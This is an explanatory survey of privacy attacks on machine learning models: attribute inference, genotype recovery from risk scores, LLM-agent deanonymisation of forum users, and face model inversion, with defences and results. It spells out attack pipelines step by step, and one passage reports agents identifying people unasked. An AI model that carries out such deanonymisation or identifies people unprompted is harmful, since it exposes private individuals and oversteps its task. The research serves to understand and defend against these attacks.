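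1. Fill in one possible genotype alongside the known facts, and run the model to get a predicted dose.
2. Calculate how well this prediction fits the target's true dose, given the usual size of the model's errors.
3. Multiply the fit by the genotype's prior probability, which is its share of the patients.
4. Repeat for every possible genotype and choose the one with the largest result.

If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation *σ*, the result for a genotype *v* is

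*P*(*v*) × exp(−(*y* − *f*(*v*))² / 2*σ*²),

where *P*(*v*) is the prior, *y* is the true dose and *f*(*v*) is the dose that the model predicts for someone with that genotype. If the attacker lacks other facts too, such as the target's other medicines, they run the model for every combination and add up the results for each genotype.

Here is an invented example. The target takes 24 milligrams a week, and the standard deviation of the model's errors is 5.

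| Genotype | Prior | Predicted dose | Distance from true dose | Fit | Prior × fit | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 0.4 | 42 | 18 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| A/G | 0.4 | 32 | 8 | 0.278 | 0.111 | 37.5% |
| A/A | 0.2 | 22 | 2 | 0.923 | 0.185 | 62.3% |

Before using the model, the attacker would have given A/A, the rarest genotype, a probability of 20%. Using the model raises that to about 62%, so the attacker chooses A/A and will be wrong about three times in eight. If the target took 26 milligrams, A/A would still be the closest match, but the attacker would choose A/G because it is twice as common.

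How much an attacker can infer also depends on the model's accuracy. With a standard deviation of 20 instead of 5, the probability of A/A would rise only from 20% to 24%. A dosing model that makes good use of a gene is therefore more useful to doctors, but it also reveals more about which version of the gene a patient has.

Fredrikson and colleagues show that this method gives the fewest expected errors for an attacker who has only this information and treats the patient's attributes as independent. They acknowledge that it can do badly when the attributes are strongly connected, because separate frequencies for each attribute don't show which combinations are common.

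They called the attack "model inversion", and some researchers still do. *Robust Privacy* (2026) classes it as attribute inference because the attacker recovers only some of one person's attributes. The paper reserves "model inversion" for attacks that reconstruct typical examples of the training data.

### How well did the warfarin attack work?

The consortium had published its dataset without names, so Fredrikson and colleagues could use it as a stand-in for a private one and check their guesses against it. They trained the dosing model on data from 2,644 patients and held out another 853 for validation.

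An attacker who always guessed the most common VKORC1 genotype would be right 36% of the time, while the attack was right up to 58% of the time. The team also trained a model specifically to predict the genotype, as a benchmark for the best accuracy an attacker could hope for. That model was only about five percentage points more accurate than the attack.

The attack failed for CYP2C9. About 75% of patients have the most common combination of variants, and neither the attack nor the purpose-built model was more accurate than guessing that combination for every patient.

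Finally, the team compared patients whose records had trained the model with patients whose records had not, and the attack worked better on the training patients. The difference in accuracy is 4% in the paper's introduction, but three points in its detailed results for VKORC1, which also show a four-point difference on a measure that gives more weight to rare genotypes. The difference was small, but a gap remained on average when the team repeated the experiment with 100 other divisions of the data.

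This small difference matters more for privacy than the 22 points. Most of the attack's success comes from the fact that people with some genotypes need less warfarin. This fact exposes even patients who never took part in a study, much as the Lithuanian average exposed Terry Gross's height. The attacker's accuracy on the validation patients measures how much an attacker can infer about people whose records the model never used. Any extra accuracy on the training patients must come from the effect of their own records on the model.

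Francis and Wagner (2025) make this argument forcefully in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*. They note that the attack's advantage falls from 22% to 3% if the comparison is with held-out patients, and conclude that the 2014 study was wrong about the risk from the model. That conclusion is a little unfair, because Fredrikson and colleagues described the gap between the two groups as a leak "specifically about those patients". But Francis and Wagner are right that 22 points greatly overstates the leak from the training records. Researchers still dispute how much of such an attack's success is ordinary statistical guesswork.

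A validation patient may not care about the distinction if an insurer has guessed their genotype correctly. But to prevent the inference, the consortium would have had to withhold the link between the gene and the dose, which was the point of the research. The leak from training records is easier to address in principle, but when Fredrikson and colleagues tried differential privacy, the settings that stopped the leak made the simulated dosing more dangerous.

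### Counts on the branches of a decision tree

A second study, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart's *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), provides much stronger evidence of a leak. It concerned decision trees, models that sort people by a series of questions, such as whether they smoke and whether they are over 45. Each possible series of answers forms a path through the tree, and for each path the tree predicts the most common outcome among the training respondents who followed it.

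The trees came from BigML, an online service whose customers can train models and share them. One used a survey that the news site FiveThirtyEight had commissioned to find out whether people who like their steak rare also take more risks. Another used answers about marital happiness from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. The attacker knew most of a respondent's answers and wanted to learn a sensitive one. In the steak survey, this was whether the person had ever cheated on a partner, and in the General Social Survey, whether they had watched an X-rated film in the past year.

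Fredrikson and colleagues first tried the warfarin method. A tree predicts a category rather than a number, so they replaced the bell curve with a table showing how often the tree predicts each category when another is correct. The attacker fills in "yes" and then "no" for the sensitive question and sees which prediction fits better. In the General Social Survey, about 60% of the people this method identified as having watched an X-rated film had said they hadn't.

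The method had so many false positives because it used too little information. "No" was the more common answer in both surveys, so the attacker guesses "yes" only when that answer makes the tree's prediction fit the respondent's known outcome much better. But trees make mistakes, and a "yes" can improve the fit by accident. The attacker knows how many people said "yes" overall but not how many said it among people with similar answers to the other questions.

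BigML provided some of this missing information. If a tree's owner made it downloadable, the file included the number of training respondents on each path. Suppose a target's known answers leave two possible paths, one for people who have cheated and one for people who haven't. If nine training respondents followed the first path and one followed the second, the target has probably cheated, even if cheating is rare in the survey as a whole. Fredrikson and colleagues used these counts in a new, white-box version of the attack.

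| Sensitive answer | Method | "Yes" guesses that were right (precision) | True "yes" answers found (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated on a partner | Warfarin method | 85.7% | 21.1% |
| Cheated on a partner | With path counts | 100% | 21.1% |
| Watched an X-rated film | Warfarin method | 38.8% | 1.0% |
| Watched an X-rated film | With path counts | 100% | 0.7% |

The counts removed every false positive but didn't help the attacker find more people. The percentages for the steak survey imply that 57 of its 332 usable respondents had admitted to cheating, and that the attack identified 12 of them. In the General Social Survey, which had 16,127 usable respondents, the attack identified only about 20 people out of roughly 3,000.

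Overall accuracy would be a misleading measure here. Guessing that nobody in the General Social Survey had watched an X-rated film would be right 82% of the time, slightly more often than the attack. But that guess would expose nobody, while the attack would produce a short list of names of people who had, with no mistakes.

These results are for trees that BigML's customers had trained on the whole survey, so every target was in the training data. To test the attack on other people, the team trained 100 new trees, each on a random half of the respondents, and attacked both halves. In the steak survey, the white-box attack's precision was on average 593 times as high for respondents in the training half as for the others, and its recall was 371 times as high. The attack was almost useless against people whose answers had not been used to train the tree, so the tree must have been revealing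 the training respondents' own answers. In the warfarin study, by contrast, most of the attacker's success carried over to patients outside the training data.

A likely reason is that some paths had very few people on them. Fredrikson and colleagues mention a tree with about 200 paths, and 332 respondents spread over that many would leave only one or two on each. A count for such a path is nearly an individual record, like a table about a census block with one resident. The attacker must know that the target took part in the survey, because a "yes" guess about anyone else is worth very little.

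### Newer attacks on models

*Taipan* (2026) credits the 2015 study with establishing the basic method of trying each possible value of a hidden attribute and seeing how the model responds, although the warfarin attack already worked this way. Later attackers have needed less information. Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, used a version that doesn't require priors. The attacker knows the true outcome for a person, such as a high income, and asks the model for one prediction with the person's marital status set to "married" and another with it set to "single". If only one value produces the true outcome, the attacker chooses that value. If both do, the attacker chooses the one that gives the more confident prediction.

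Such attacks often work only modestly well across a whole dataset, but Kabir and colleagues found a way to identify the groups most vulnerable to them. The attacker compares how much the model's confidence changes in each group when the hidden attribute changes. A large change suggests that the attribute and the outcome are closely connected in that group, which makes the attribute easier to guess. The attacker can rank the groups using only the model's outputs, then target the most vulnerable ones.

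On Adult, a standard dataset about American workers, the attack was right about 70% of the time overall. For the most exposed 10% of people, it was right 82% of the time when the attacker chose groups by occupation, and 87% when the attacker also used type of employer, race and sex. On a dataset of hospital patients, accuracy rose from about 61% overall to 100% for the most exposed 1%. Adult is the more realistic test, however, because Kabir and colleagues had set the strength of the connection in each group of patients themselves.

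They also considered an attacker who has no access to the model but has similar data about other people. With data that perfectly matched the training set, this attacker was right 82% of the time about the top 10% by occupation, the same as the attacker with the model. With less well-matched data, accuracy fell to 65%. The model was therefore a good substitute for data that a real attacker would struggle to obtain. But the attack depends on a connection shared by a whole group, so these accuracies alone don't show that the model leaked anyone's own record.

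Many services now explain their predictions by listing how much each input contributed, for example so that a rejected loan applicant can see what counted against them. These explanations can also reveal sensitive facts about a person. A 2026 review, *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, describes experiments in which Duddu and Boutet inferred race or sex from explanations on four datasets. They inferred these attributes better from the explanations alone than from the predictions alone. They could do so even when the developers had removed the attribute from the training data and the model's inputs, because other inputs were related to it. The review recommends comparing such results with what an attacker could guess from these related inputs without the explanation.

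A model's internal calculations can also contain facts that it was not trained to predict. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts eye colour from profile pictures. An attacker with white-box access runs pictures of people whose ethnicity is known through the model and collects the embeddings, which are the model's internal representations of the pictures. The attacker trains a second program to predict ethnicity from these embeddings, then applies it to the embedding of the target's picture. This can work even if the target is not in the training data, because the information comes from the target's own picture.

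A model restricted to short answers can still reveal a hidden fact. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial model that can return only a choice from a list, a score or the probability of a "yes". Applications give the model background information that their users may not see. The researchers wrote inputs that made the model's answer depend on a private fact in this information, then inferred the fact from the answer.

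### Recovering genes from a risk score

The most accurate of the recent attacks returns to genetics. A polygenic risk score estimates a person's inherited risk of a disease from many positions in their DNA. At each position, the person has zero, one or two copies of a particular variant. The score multiplies the number of copies by a published weight and adds up the results:

score = *β*₁*g*₁ + *β*₂*g*₂ + … + *β*ₙ*g*ₙ,

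where each *β* is a weight and each *g* is 0, 1 or 2. DNA testing companies give their customers such scores, and some customers post them online to ask for advice. It seems safe to share one number that summarises dozens of genotypes.

Nikitin and Gürsoy (2026), in *Private information leakage from polygenic risk scores*, found that a person's genotypes can often be recovered from their risk score. Suppose a score adds a weight for each copy of three variants, and the weights are 0.213, 0.187 and 0.342. Only one of the 27 possible genotype combinations gives a score of 0.555, and it has one copy of the first variant, none of the second and one of the third. If the weights were rounded to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 and the score was 0.5, two combinations would fit, and an attacker could not tell whether the person had the first variant or the second. Real weights can have up to 16 digits, according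 to the New York Genome Center's *Sharing genetic risk scores can unwittingly reveal secrets* (2026), so a score based on few positions may have very few solutions.

With 50 positions there are about 7 × 10²³ combinations, too many to try one at a time. Nikitin and Gürsoy's program splits the positions into two halves, works out possible sums for each half and looks for pairs that add up to the score. If several combinations fit, it ranks them by how common their genotypes are among people of the target's ancestry. The priors played the same role in the warfarin attack. An attacker who has several of a person's scores can solve the shortest first and use the results to help solve longer ones that share some of its positions.

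They tested the attack on genomes from a public research collection, using 298 scores with up to 50 positions each. The median accuracy was 94.6%, and on average the attack correctly recovered 2,450 of a person's genotypes. The attack did significantly better than guessing the most common genotype for each person's ancestry. The recovered genotypes could also identify people. The 27 positions in a typical score were enough to single out 95% of the participants in a group of 487,000.

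Nikitin and Gürsoy's attack is much more accurate than the warfarin attack because a risk score is calculated exactly from the person's genotypes, while a stable warfarin dose is established during treatment in a clinic and depends on many other things. The target of a risk-score attack need not have been in the training data, so comparing training patients with other patients would miss the leak. The attacker gets the information from the target's own score, so the attack's results should be compared with what the attacker could have guessed from the target's ancestry.

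Models that calculate genetic risk scores can also leak their training data. Paige, Bell and colleagues (2021) showed in *Reconstructing Genotypes in Private Genomic Databases from Genetic Risk Scores* that if researchers train two models on largely the same participants, an attacker can often work out the genotypes of people who were in only one of the groups. The hospital planner found his colleague's sick days in much the same way, by comparing two totals that differed by one person.

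The risk-score attack has limits. Nikitin and Gürsoy judged at least 447 of the 4,723 models in a public catalogue to be vulnerable, but an attacker with no other information cannot use the method on scores that use thousands of positions. The attacker must also obtain the person's score. Gürsoy told the New York Genome Center's interviewer that the risk is low but some leakage is possible under certain conditions. Ying Wang of Massachusetts General Hospital, commenting on the work, agreed that existing data protections and the computation required limit the danger, but said that clinics should treat small models as potentially sensitive when they report results and ask patients for consent.

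## What can a language model work out from text it is allowed to read?

An attacker can learn a secret from a dosing model or a decision tree only by exploiting something the developers put into it, such as a link between a gene and a dose or a count of training respondents. A large language model, which is a program trained on huge amounts of text, is more general because it can answer questions about any text a user gives it. An attacker can use it to learn about the text's writer even if its training data includes nothing about that person, because the model can apply general knowledge to the writer's words.

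*Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) gives the example of a forum user who complains about always getting stuck at an intersection on the way to work, "waiting for a hook turn". The comment doesn't name a place, but OpenAI's GPT-4 inferred that the writer lives in Melbourne, where hook turns are common. Staab and colleagues distinguish such inference from memorisation, in which a model repeats text from its training data. Inference can expose personal details about the author of any text that someone gives the model, even if that text was not in the training data.

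Encryption and access control don't prevent a language model from inferring private information from text, because the person running the model may be entitled to read that text. A chatbot provider can read its customers' questions, a manager may have access to staff messages, and a researcher may hold interview transcripts.

### Guessing personal details from Reddit comments

Staab and colleagues tested how well language models could infer personal facts from 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They read the comments themselves and recorded each writer's age, sex, education, occupation, income, location, place of birth and relationship status wherever they could work it out. They asked each of nine models for three guesses at each recorded fact.

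GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate when guessing sex (97.8%) and least accurate when guessing income (62.5%). Its 86.2% accuracy for location is more impressive than its accuracy for sex, because it had to name a place without a list of options.

The researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and counted only facts of which they were fairly certain. That left 1,066 facts, or about two of the eight for each person, so the figures don't show that GPT-4 could infer 85% of the facts about any Reddit user. The researchers also counted an answer as right if it matched their own, which they could not check with the writers. The study is therefore better evidence that a model can replace a careful human reader than that it can outdo one. Staab and colleagues estimate that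 the models needed a hundredth of the money and 1/240 of the time that human readers did.

Much smaller models can now make such inferences too. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) compared ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 525 synthetic conversations. Larger models tended to do better within a family, but Llama-2-13B did worse than several smaller models from other families. Models that were trained on more text or could take in longer inputs were generally more accurate, but they also differed in other ways. Makhlouf and colleagues conclude that none of these factors explains the results by itself, so an organisation can't judge the risk from a model's size alone.

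### From personal details to a name

Researchers knew long before language models that a few ordinary facts can identify someone. In 2000, Latanya Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, sex and date of birth together single out about 87% of the US population. In 2006, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a few film ratings could link people in a dataset that Netflix had published without names to their public profiles on the film site IMDb. Both studies used data already arranged in columns. An investigator who wanted to identify someone from forum posts had to read the posts and search for the writer by hand, and the effort this took was the main protection for people who posted under pseudonyms.

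Language models can now do much of this work as agents, which can take actions such as searching the web. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the Netflix problem in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. In the version with the least information about each person, the agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for a traditional matching program. In other tests, agents sometimes linked data to a person when nobody had asked them to identify anyone.

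Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether agents could identify people from their own writing. The test covered 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers. An agent then searched the web for the person behind the summary. It named 226 of the 338 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, so 90% of the names it gave were right. It gave no name for almost all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

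The team also tried the agent on people who had not revealed who they were. The AI company Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI. Lermen and colleagues selected 33 who had discussed their past research, and the agent proposed names for 11 of them. The researchers checked these names by hand and judged nine to be correct. The other two people's careers contradicted details in the transcripts. The researchers had no list of the real participants, so they acknowledge that they can't verify the exact accuracy.

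### Matching accounts in four stages

An agent that searches the open web is hard to study, because researchers can't easily separate what the model contributes from what the search engine does. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second attack, which looks for the same person in two fixed collections of profiles. It has four stages:

1. Extract. A model reads each person's posts and summarises the details that might help to identify them, such as jobs, places and interests.
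2. Search. The program turns each summary into an embedding, the kind of list of numbers that face recognition systems use, and finds the candidates whose lists are most similar to the target's.
3. Reason. A model compares the target with this shortlist and either picks the best match or declines to choose. A more capable model can then check the choice.
4. Calibrate. The program ranks the proposed matches by confidence, and the attacker sets a cut-off. A higher cut-off gives fewer names but fewer mistakes.

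They used this method to look for the Hacker News accounts of 987 LinkedIn users among about 89,000 candidates. The table shows each method's recall (the share of the 987 users it matched correctly) when the cut-off was set so that 90% or 99% of its proposed matches were correct.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation of the Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
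| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With the reasoning stage | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At the stricter setting, the full attack correctly matched about 445 people and made four or five mistakes. Embeddings could find plausible candidates but were poor at choosing between them, so the reasoning stage improved the results most.

The 0.1% result makes the contrast with older methods look larger than it is, because the Netflix attack was designed for ratings and the team had to adapt it to employers, cities and programming languages. In a test closer to its original purpose, the team tried to link people's comments in a general film forum on Reddit to the same people's comments in specialist film forums. At 99% precision, the older method found nobody and the new one found 2.8%. The new attack worked much better on people who had mentioned more films in both places. At 90% precision, it found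 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

### Would the attacks work on people who hide?

Lermen and colleagues could check their results on Hacker News only because the users had revealed who they were. People who link a forum account to their CV probably take less care to hide their identity than someone with a secret account, and removing the link afterwards doesn't change what they wrote. The researchers acknowledge that their recall may therefore be too high, but they expect the rate of false matches to carry over better to other people.

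Even if it does, precision also depends on how many targets can be found at all. Every LinkedIn user in the test had an account among the candidates, which a real attacker could not assume. Let *π* be the share of targets who do have one. Of these, the attack matches a share *T* correctly and a share *M* to the wrong account. Of the targets without an account, it wrongly matches a share *F*. Then

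precision = *πT* / (*πT* + *πM* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

Suppose *T* is 50%, *M* is 2% and *F* is 1%. If every target has an account, 96% of the proposed matches are right. If only one target in a hundred has an account, only 33% are right, even though the attack is no worse at comparing profiles.

When few targets have a match, an attacker can compensate by raising the cut-off for accepting one. In a test on Reddit histories split into earlier and later halves, Lermen and colleagues estimated that the attack could still find at least 9% of the people who had a match, at 90% precision (nine in ten reported matches correct), even if only one target in 10,000 had one. The evidence for this estimate is thin, because it allows only about one false match per million targets without a match, and the team tested 5,000 such targets.

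To get around the lack of verified answers, Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, had a model write fictional interviews about using AI at work, based on public facts about 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users invite questions. They then removed direct identifiers and asked agents to name the interviewees. The five best of 15 set-ups each named 47% to 48% correctly. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy for six of the set-ups, whose most confident answers were right 89% to 97% of the time.

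Three models could identify 15% to 28% of the interviewees without searching the web, because they had learned public facts about these people during training. Memorisation can therefore help with inference even when the interview itself was not in the training data.

Wen and Li warn against treating their results as an estimate for the general population, because everyone in the test had a public presence online. They also examined all 1,250 real interviews Anthropic had released, most of them with non-scientists, and verified matches for 43, or 3.4%. This figure is more realistic for ordinary participants, although it excludes any correct matches they could not verify.

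Wrong answers can also do harm. When the right name appeared in an agent's search results but the agent gave a different answer, it named another specific person 82% of the time. That person might then be blamed for something a stranger had said.

### What a provider can infer from a question

Every question a person asks a chatbot gives its provider text to analyse. Salemi and Zamani (2026), in *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, measured how much a question reveals in a service that tailors its answers to each user. For each of 200 questions, a model picked one fact from the asker's profile, such as their occupation, religion or political leaning, and wrote several plausible but false alternatives. An attacking model then received the question, an ordinary answer to it and five options for the fact. It chose correctly 55% of the time, against 20% for random guessing. Paraphrasing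 the questions made little difference, so the clues came mainly from what people asked rather than how they worded it.

The 55% result comes from a test that covered one fact per person and gave the attacker a short list that was certain to include the right answer. A real provider would not have such a list, and the result doesn't measure how much of everything about a user it could infer. The question also revealed little about exactly who had asked it. When the attacker had to pick the asker's profile from five similar ones, it was right 22.5% of the time.

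Salemi and Zamani propose a service that keeps the profile on the user's device, where a small model uses it to correct the text that the provider's larger model drafts. This raised the attacker's accuracy only from 55% to 58.5%, whereas sending the whole profile to the provider raised it to 100%. Most of the remaining exposure came from the question, which the user has to send to get an answer.

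Some companies offer to hide a customer's identity by passing questions to a language model provider without the customer's name or internet address, but the provider can still read the text. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a provider could link these anonymous conversations to earlier ones from named accounts. Their attack computed an embedding of each conversation and looked for the most similar earlier ones.

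The attack correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of people who used AI to write software, and for up to about 10% of users in a more general collection. At this setting, it also wrongly linked 10% of the users who had no earlier account. The result for developers comes from only about 30 people, who may be unusually easy to recognise because they keep returning to the same project. The team had already removed the developers' usernames, file paths and project names.

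### Why isn't it enough to remove names?

Organisations that publish or share text often use software to mask names, places, dates and similar details. When Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments from their study through a commercial tool of this kind, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. The tool worked best when people had stated a fact plainly. Such software can remove the word "Melbourne", for example, but it is not designed to remove "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre associated with the city. Accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the easiest facts to infer, but only from 69% to 62% on the hardest.

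It also checks details one at a time, but a person may be identifiable only from a combination of them. Many people share a job title, many have worked on a certain kind of project and many lived abroad in a given year, but perhaps only one person fits all three descriptions. The hospital planner found his colleague in the same way, from her sex, department and year of birth.

Wen and Li compared several defences on 143 of their fictional interviews. At least one of 12 attacking set-ups had previously solved each interview. The table shows the average share of interviewees that the attackers identified.

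| Defence | Identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Mask names and similar details | 62.0% |
| Mask, then paraphrase | 45.9% |
| Remove passages that a model judges identifying | 35.1% |
| Replace true details with plausible false ones | 34.2% |
| Tell the attacking model not to identify people | 21.6% |

After masking, at least one attacker could still identify the person in 85.3% of the interviews. False details worked much better, but some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. False details also make the interview less useful to anyone who wants to know what the person said.

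The instruction not to identify people had the lowest average, but it is a weak defence because the attacker usually controls the instructions. Even when a model follows it, the model's search records may reveal the person's identity. One set-up never named anyone under this instruction, yet its searches had found the right person in 62% of the interviews.

A more promising approach is adversarial anonymisation, which *GRASP* (2026) describes. One language model tries to infer personal facts from a text, another edits the text to hide them, and the two take turns. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) extends this approach with a web search for unusual details that might identify the speaker. Its program masks the risky passages, writes several replacements and chooses the version that reveals least.

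They tested it on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews that an earlier attack had linked to someone. After ordinary masking, three attacking models could still identify between 26 and 40 of the interviewees. An earlier adversarial method reduced this to between 10 and 12, and the new program reduced it to between 0 and 7. The new program kept 72% to 76% of the information that the team had defined as useful for research, but it does not guarantee that a stronger attacker would fail. Some methods based on differential privacy offer a formal guarantee, but they often randomly change individual words, which can make a long interview hard to read.

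Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, tried to protect short comments before people post them. Their rewriting program looks for the words that contribute most to a model's guess. On synthetic comments, it reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 71% to 27–28%. An earlier adversarial method did about as well when it used the same strong model for the rewriting.

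Rewriting hid some facts much better than others. In a test with a smaller model, accuracy on location fell from 74% to 7%, but accuracy on income fell only from 51% to 41%. Accuracy on gender fell from 79% to 53%, which is close to a coin toss.

Yan and colleagues also added a string of characters to the end of each comment, chosen by trial and error to make a model refuse to answer. Together with rewriting, this cut accuracy to below 5% on most of the open models they tested. The defender needs the model's internal probabilities to find such a string, and these were not available for GPT-4o. An attacker who noticed the string could delete it.

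Pham and colleagues tried to protect anonymous chatbot users by changing the users' writing style, removing identifying details and adding text meant to mislead the embedding program, but none of these meaningfully reduced the share of users that the attack could link. A rewritten question still has to be about the same subject to get a useful answer.

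## Can training data be reconstructed from a trained model?

A face recognition model takes a photograph and returns a name, usually with a confidence score for each person it can recognise. In a model inversion attack, the attacker starts with a name and searches for the image that gets the highest confidence score for that person. If the model learned the person's appearance from private photographs, the resulting image may resemble that person, even if the photographs never left a secure server.

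The attack on the warfarin model tried every possible value of a hidden gene, but there are too many possible photographs to try them all. Even the small black-and-white pictures in the 2015 face attack had about 10,000 pixels, so the attacker needed another way to find a good image.

### The 2015 face attack

The study in which Fredrikson and colleagues attacked decision trees also included an attack on face recognition. They trained models on a public collection with ten photographs of each of 40 people, using seven per person for training. The attacker knows the target's name and can obtain the model's confidence scores, but has no photograph of the target. If *f*(*x*) is the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that image *x* shows the target, the attack tries to minimise the cost

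*c*(*x*) = 1 − *f*(*x*).

It proceeds as follows:

1. Start with an image in which every pixel is zero.
2. Calculate the gradient, ∇*c*(*x*), which gives the rate at which the cost would change if each pixel became slightly brighter.
3. Replace *x* with *x* − *λ*∇*c*(*x*), where *λ* is a step size of 0.1. If brightening a pixel would lower the cost, this step brightens it.
4. Repeat until the cost stops improving, or for at most 5,000 steps, and keep the image with the lowest cost.

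The team attacked three models. The simplest, softmax regression, scores each person by multiplying every pixel by a weight and adding up the results. A person's weights therefore form a rough picture of what distinguishes that person from the others, and the search took 1.4 seconds on average. The other two models were neural networks, which calculate intermediate features from the pixels before predicting a name. The search took about 21 minutes for one and 11 minutes for the other.

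To test whether the reconstructed faces were recognisable, the team showed paid online workers each face beside five photographs and asked them to pick the matching person or say that the person was not there. For the simplest model, workers were right more than 80% of the time on average. Those who had completed at least five tasks with at least 75% accuracy were right nearly 95% of the time, though selecting workers this way probably raises the figure. The two neural networks produced fainter or blurrier faces, and workers did worse with them, but still at least twice as well as if they had chosen at random from the six possible answers, which would be right just under 20% of the time.

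Later attacks showed that a weakness in the search had made the neural networks look safer than the simplest model. Because the networks also made fewer recognition errors, the earlier results might have suggested that better models were safer.

An attacker needs the model's internals to calculate the gradient exactly. An outsider who sees only the scores can estimate it by changing each pixel slightly and watching the score, but this takes about 20,000 queries per step. This method worked on the simplest model in about a minute, but Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that it would take 50 to 80 days per face on the neural networks.

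They also found that rounding the confidence scores is an easy defence against outsiders. With scores rounded to the nearest 0.05, the attack on the simplest model produced no recognisable face, and at the nearest 0.1 it produced no image at all. A tiny change to one pixel rarely moves a rounded score, so the attacker can't tell which changes would raise it. But they tested rounding only against their own attack, and acknowledged that an attacker might adapt.

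### Restricting the search to realistic faces

The 2015 method failed on larger neural networks. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) tried it on three of them in *The Secret Revealer*, and a separate recognition model matched none of the resulting images to the right person. The images looked like meaningless patterns, yet the attacked networks classified them as the target with high confidence. Most possible arrangements of pixels are not faces, and a model trained only on faces can produce almost any output for those images.

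Zhang and colleagues therefore restricted the search to images that look like faces. They used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two programs that train together. A generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones. An attacker can train both on public photographs of other people. The attacker then searches for the list of numbers, *z*, that minimises

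*L*(*z*) = *L*_id(*z*) + *λL*_prior(*z*),

where

*L*_id(*z*) = −log *C*(*G*(*z*)) and *L*_prior(*z*) = −*D*(*G*(*z*)).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *G*(*z*) is the image that the generator makes from *z*.
- *C*(*G*(*z*)) is the target model's confidence that this image shows the chosen person. The identity loss, *L*_id, is about 4.6 when the confidence is 1% and about 0.01 when it is 99%.
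- *D*(*G*(*z*)) is the discriminator's score for how real the image looks. The realism loss, *L*_prior, falls as this score rises.
- *λ* sets how much realism counts relative to identity. Zhang and colleagues instead multiplied the identity loss by 100, which is equivalent to setting *λ* to 0.01.

The attacker again follows the gradient, but each step now changes *z* rather than the pixels. Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 1,500 steps from each of five random starting points and kept the result with the lowest identity loss.

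Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on models that could recognise 1,000 celebrities, using a generator trained only on images of other people. A separate recognition model identified the right person in 28% to 46% of the reconstructed images, depending on the network, and had the right person among its top five guesses for 53% to 76%. Random guessing would be right once in a thousand attempts. The attack worked best against the most advanced network. They also proved, under their own definition of a successful attack, that the more a model relies on private features to predict well, the more vulnerable it is to inversion.

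The generator could produce a plausible face without the target model, so the researchers measured how often it succeeded alone. It never succeeded without a photograph to start from. Given a photograph of the person with the middle of the face blocked out, it produced an image that the separate model matched to the right person 34% of the time. Adding the most advanced target model raised this to 82%, so about 48 percentage points of that success came from the model, and the rest came from the visible part of the photograph and general knowledge of faces.

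### Sharper images and less access

The celebrity faces were only 64 pixels square. *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) looked for a range of images of each person rather than a single best one, and improved results for both faces and chest X-rays. *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) made the main step to high resolution by using a publicly available generator that makes faces 1,024 pixels square. Earlier attackers often had to train a generator for each model they attacked, but this generator can be used against many models without further training.

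Struppek and colleagues also addressed two weaknesses of the search. With the usual identity loss, the signal that guides the search is proportional to the gap between the model's confidence and 100%, so at 99% confidence the signal is almost gone and the search stops even if the face is still wrong. They replaced this loss with one that keeps the signal strong at high confidence. They then cropped and resized each finished image in 100 random ways and kept the images that still scored highly, because a true likeness usually keeps its high score while a misleading image's score drops sharply.

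In a comparison on photographs of actors, a separate classifier matched 88% of the attack's reconstructed images to the right person, compared with 13% for the method of Zhang and colleagues. However, the attacker needs the model's parameters, for example from stealing a copy of the model or hosting it as a cloud provider.

Customers of a recognition service usually have less access, and the service may return just a name, without a score. Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, found that names alone can be enough. Their attack assumes that the most typical image of a person lies far from any image to which the model would give another name:

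1. Generate random faces until the model gives one of them the target's name.
2. Choose 32 points at a fixed distance from this face's *z*, in random directions, and ask the model to name the face at each point.
3. Average the directions that led to a wrong name, and move *z* the opposite way.
4. When all 32 faces get the target's name, increase the distance by 30% and repeat.

The table shows how often a separate classifier recognised the right person in the final image. The "later white-box attack" uses the target model to help train its generator.

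| Photographs | Zhang and colleagues (white-box) | Later white-box attack | Attack using scores | Attack using names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 32.0% | 82.0% | 1.7% | 75.7% |
| PubFig83 | 24.0% | 62.0% | 2.0% | 66.0% |
| FaceScrub | 19.0% | 48.0% | 0.5% | 35.7% |

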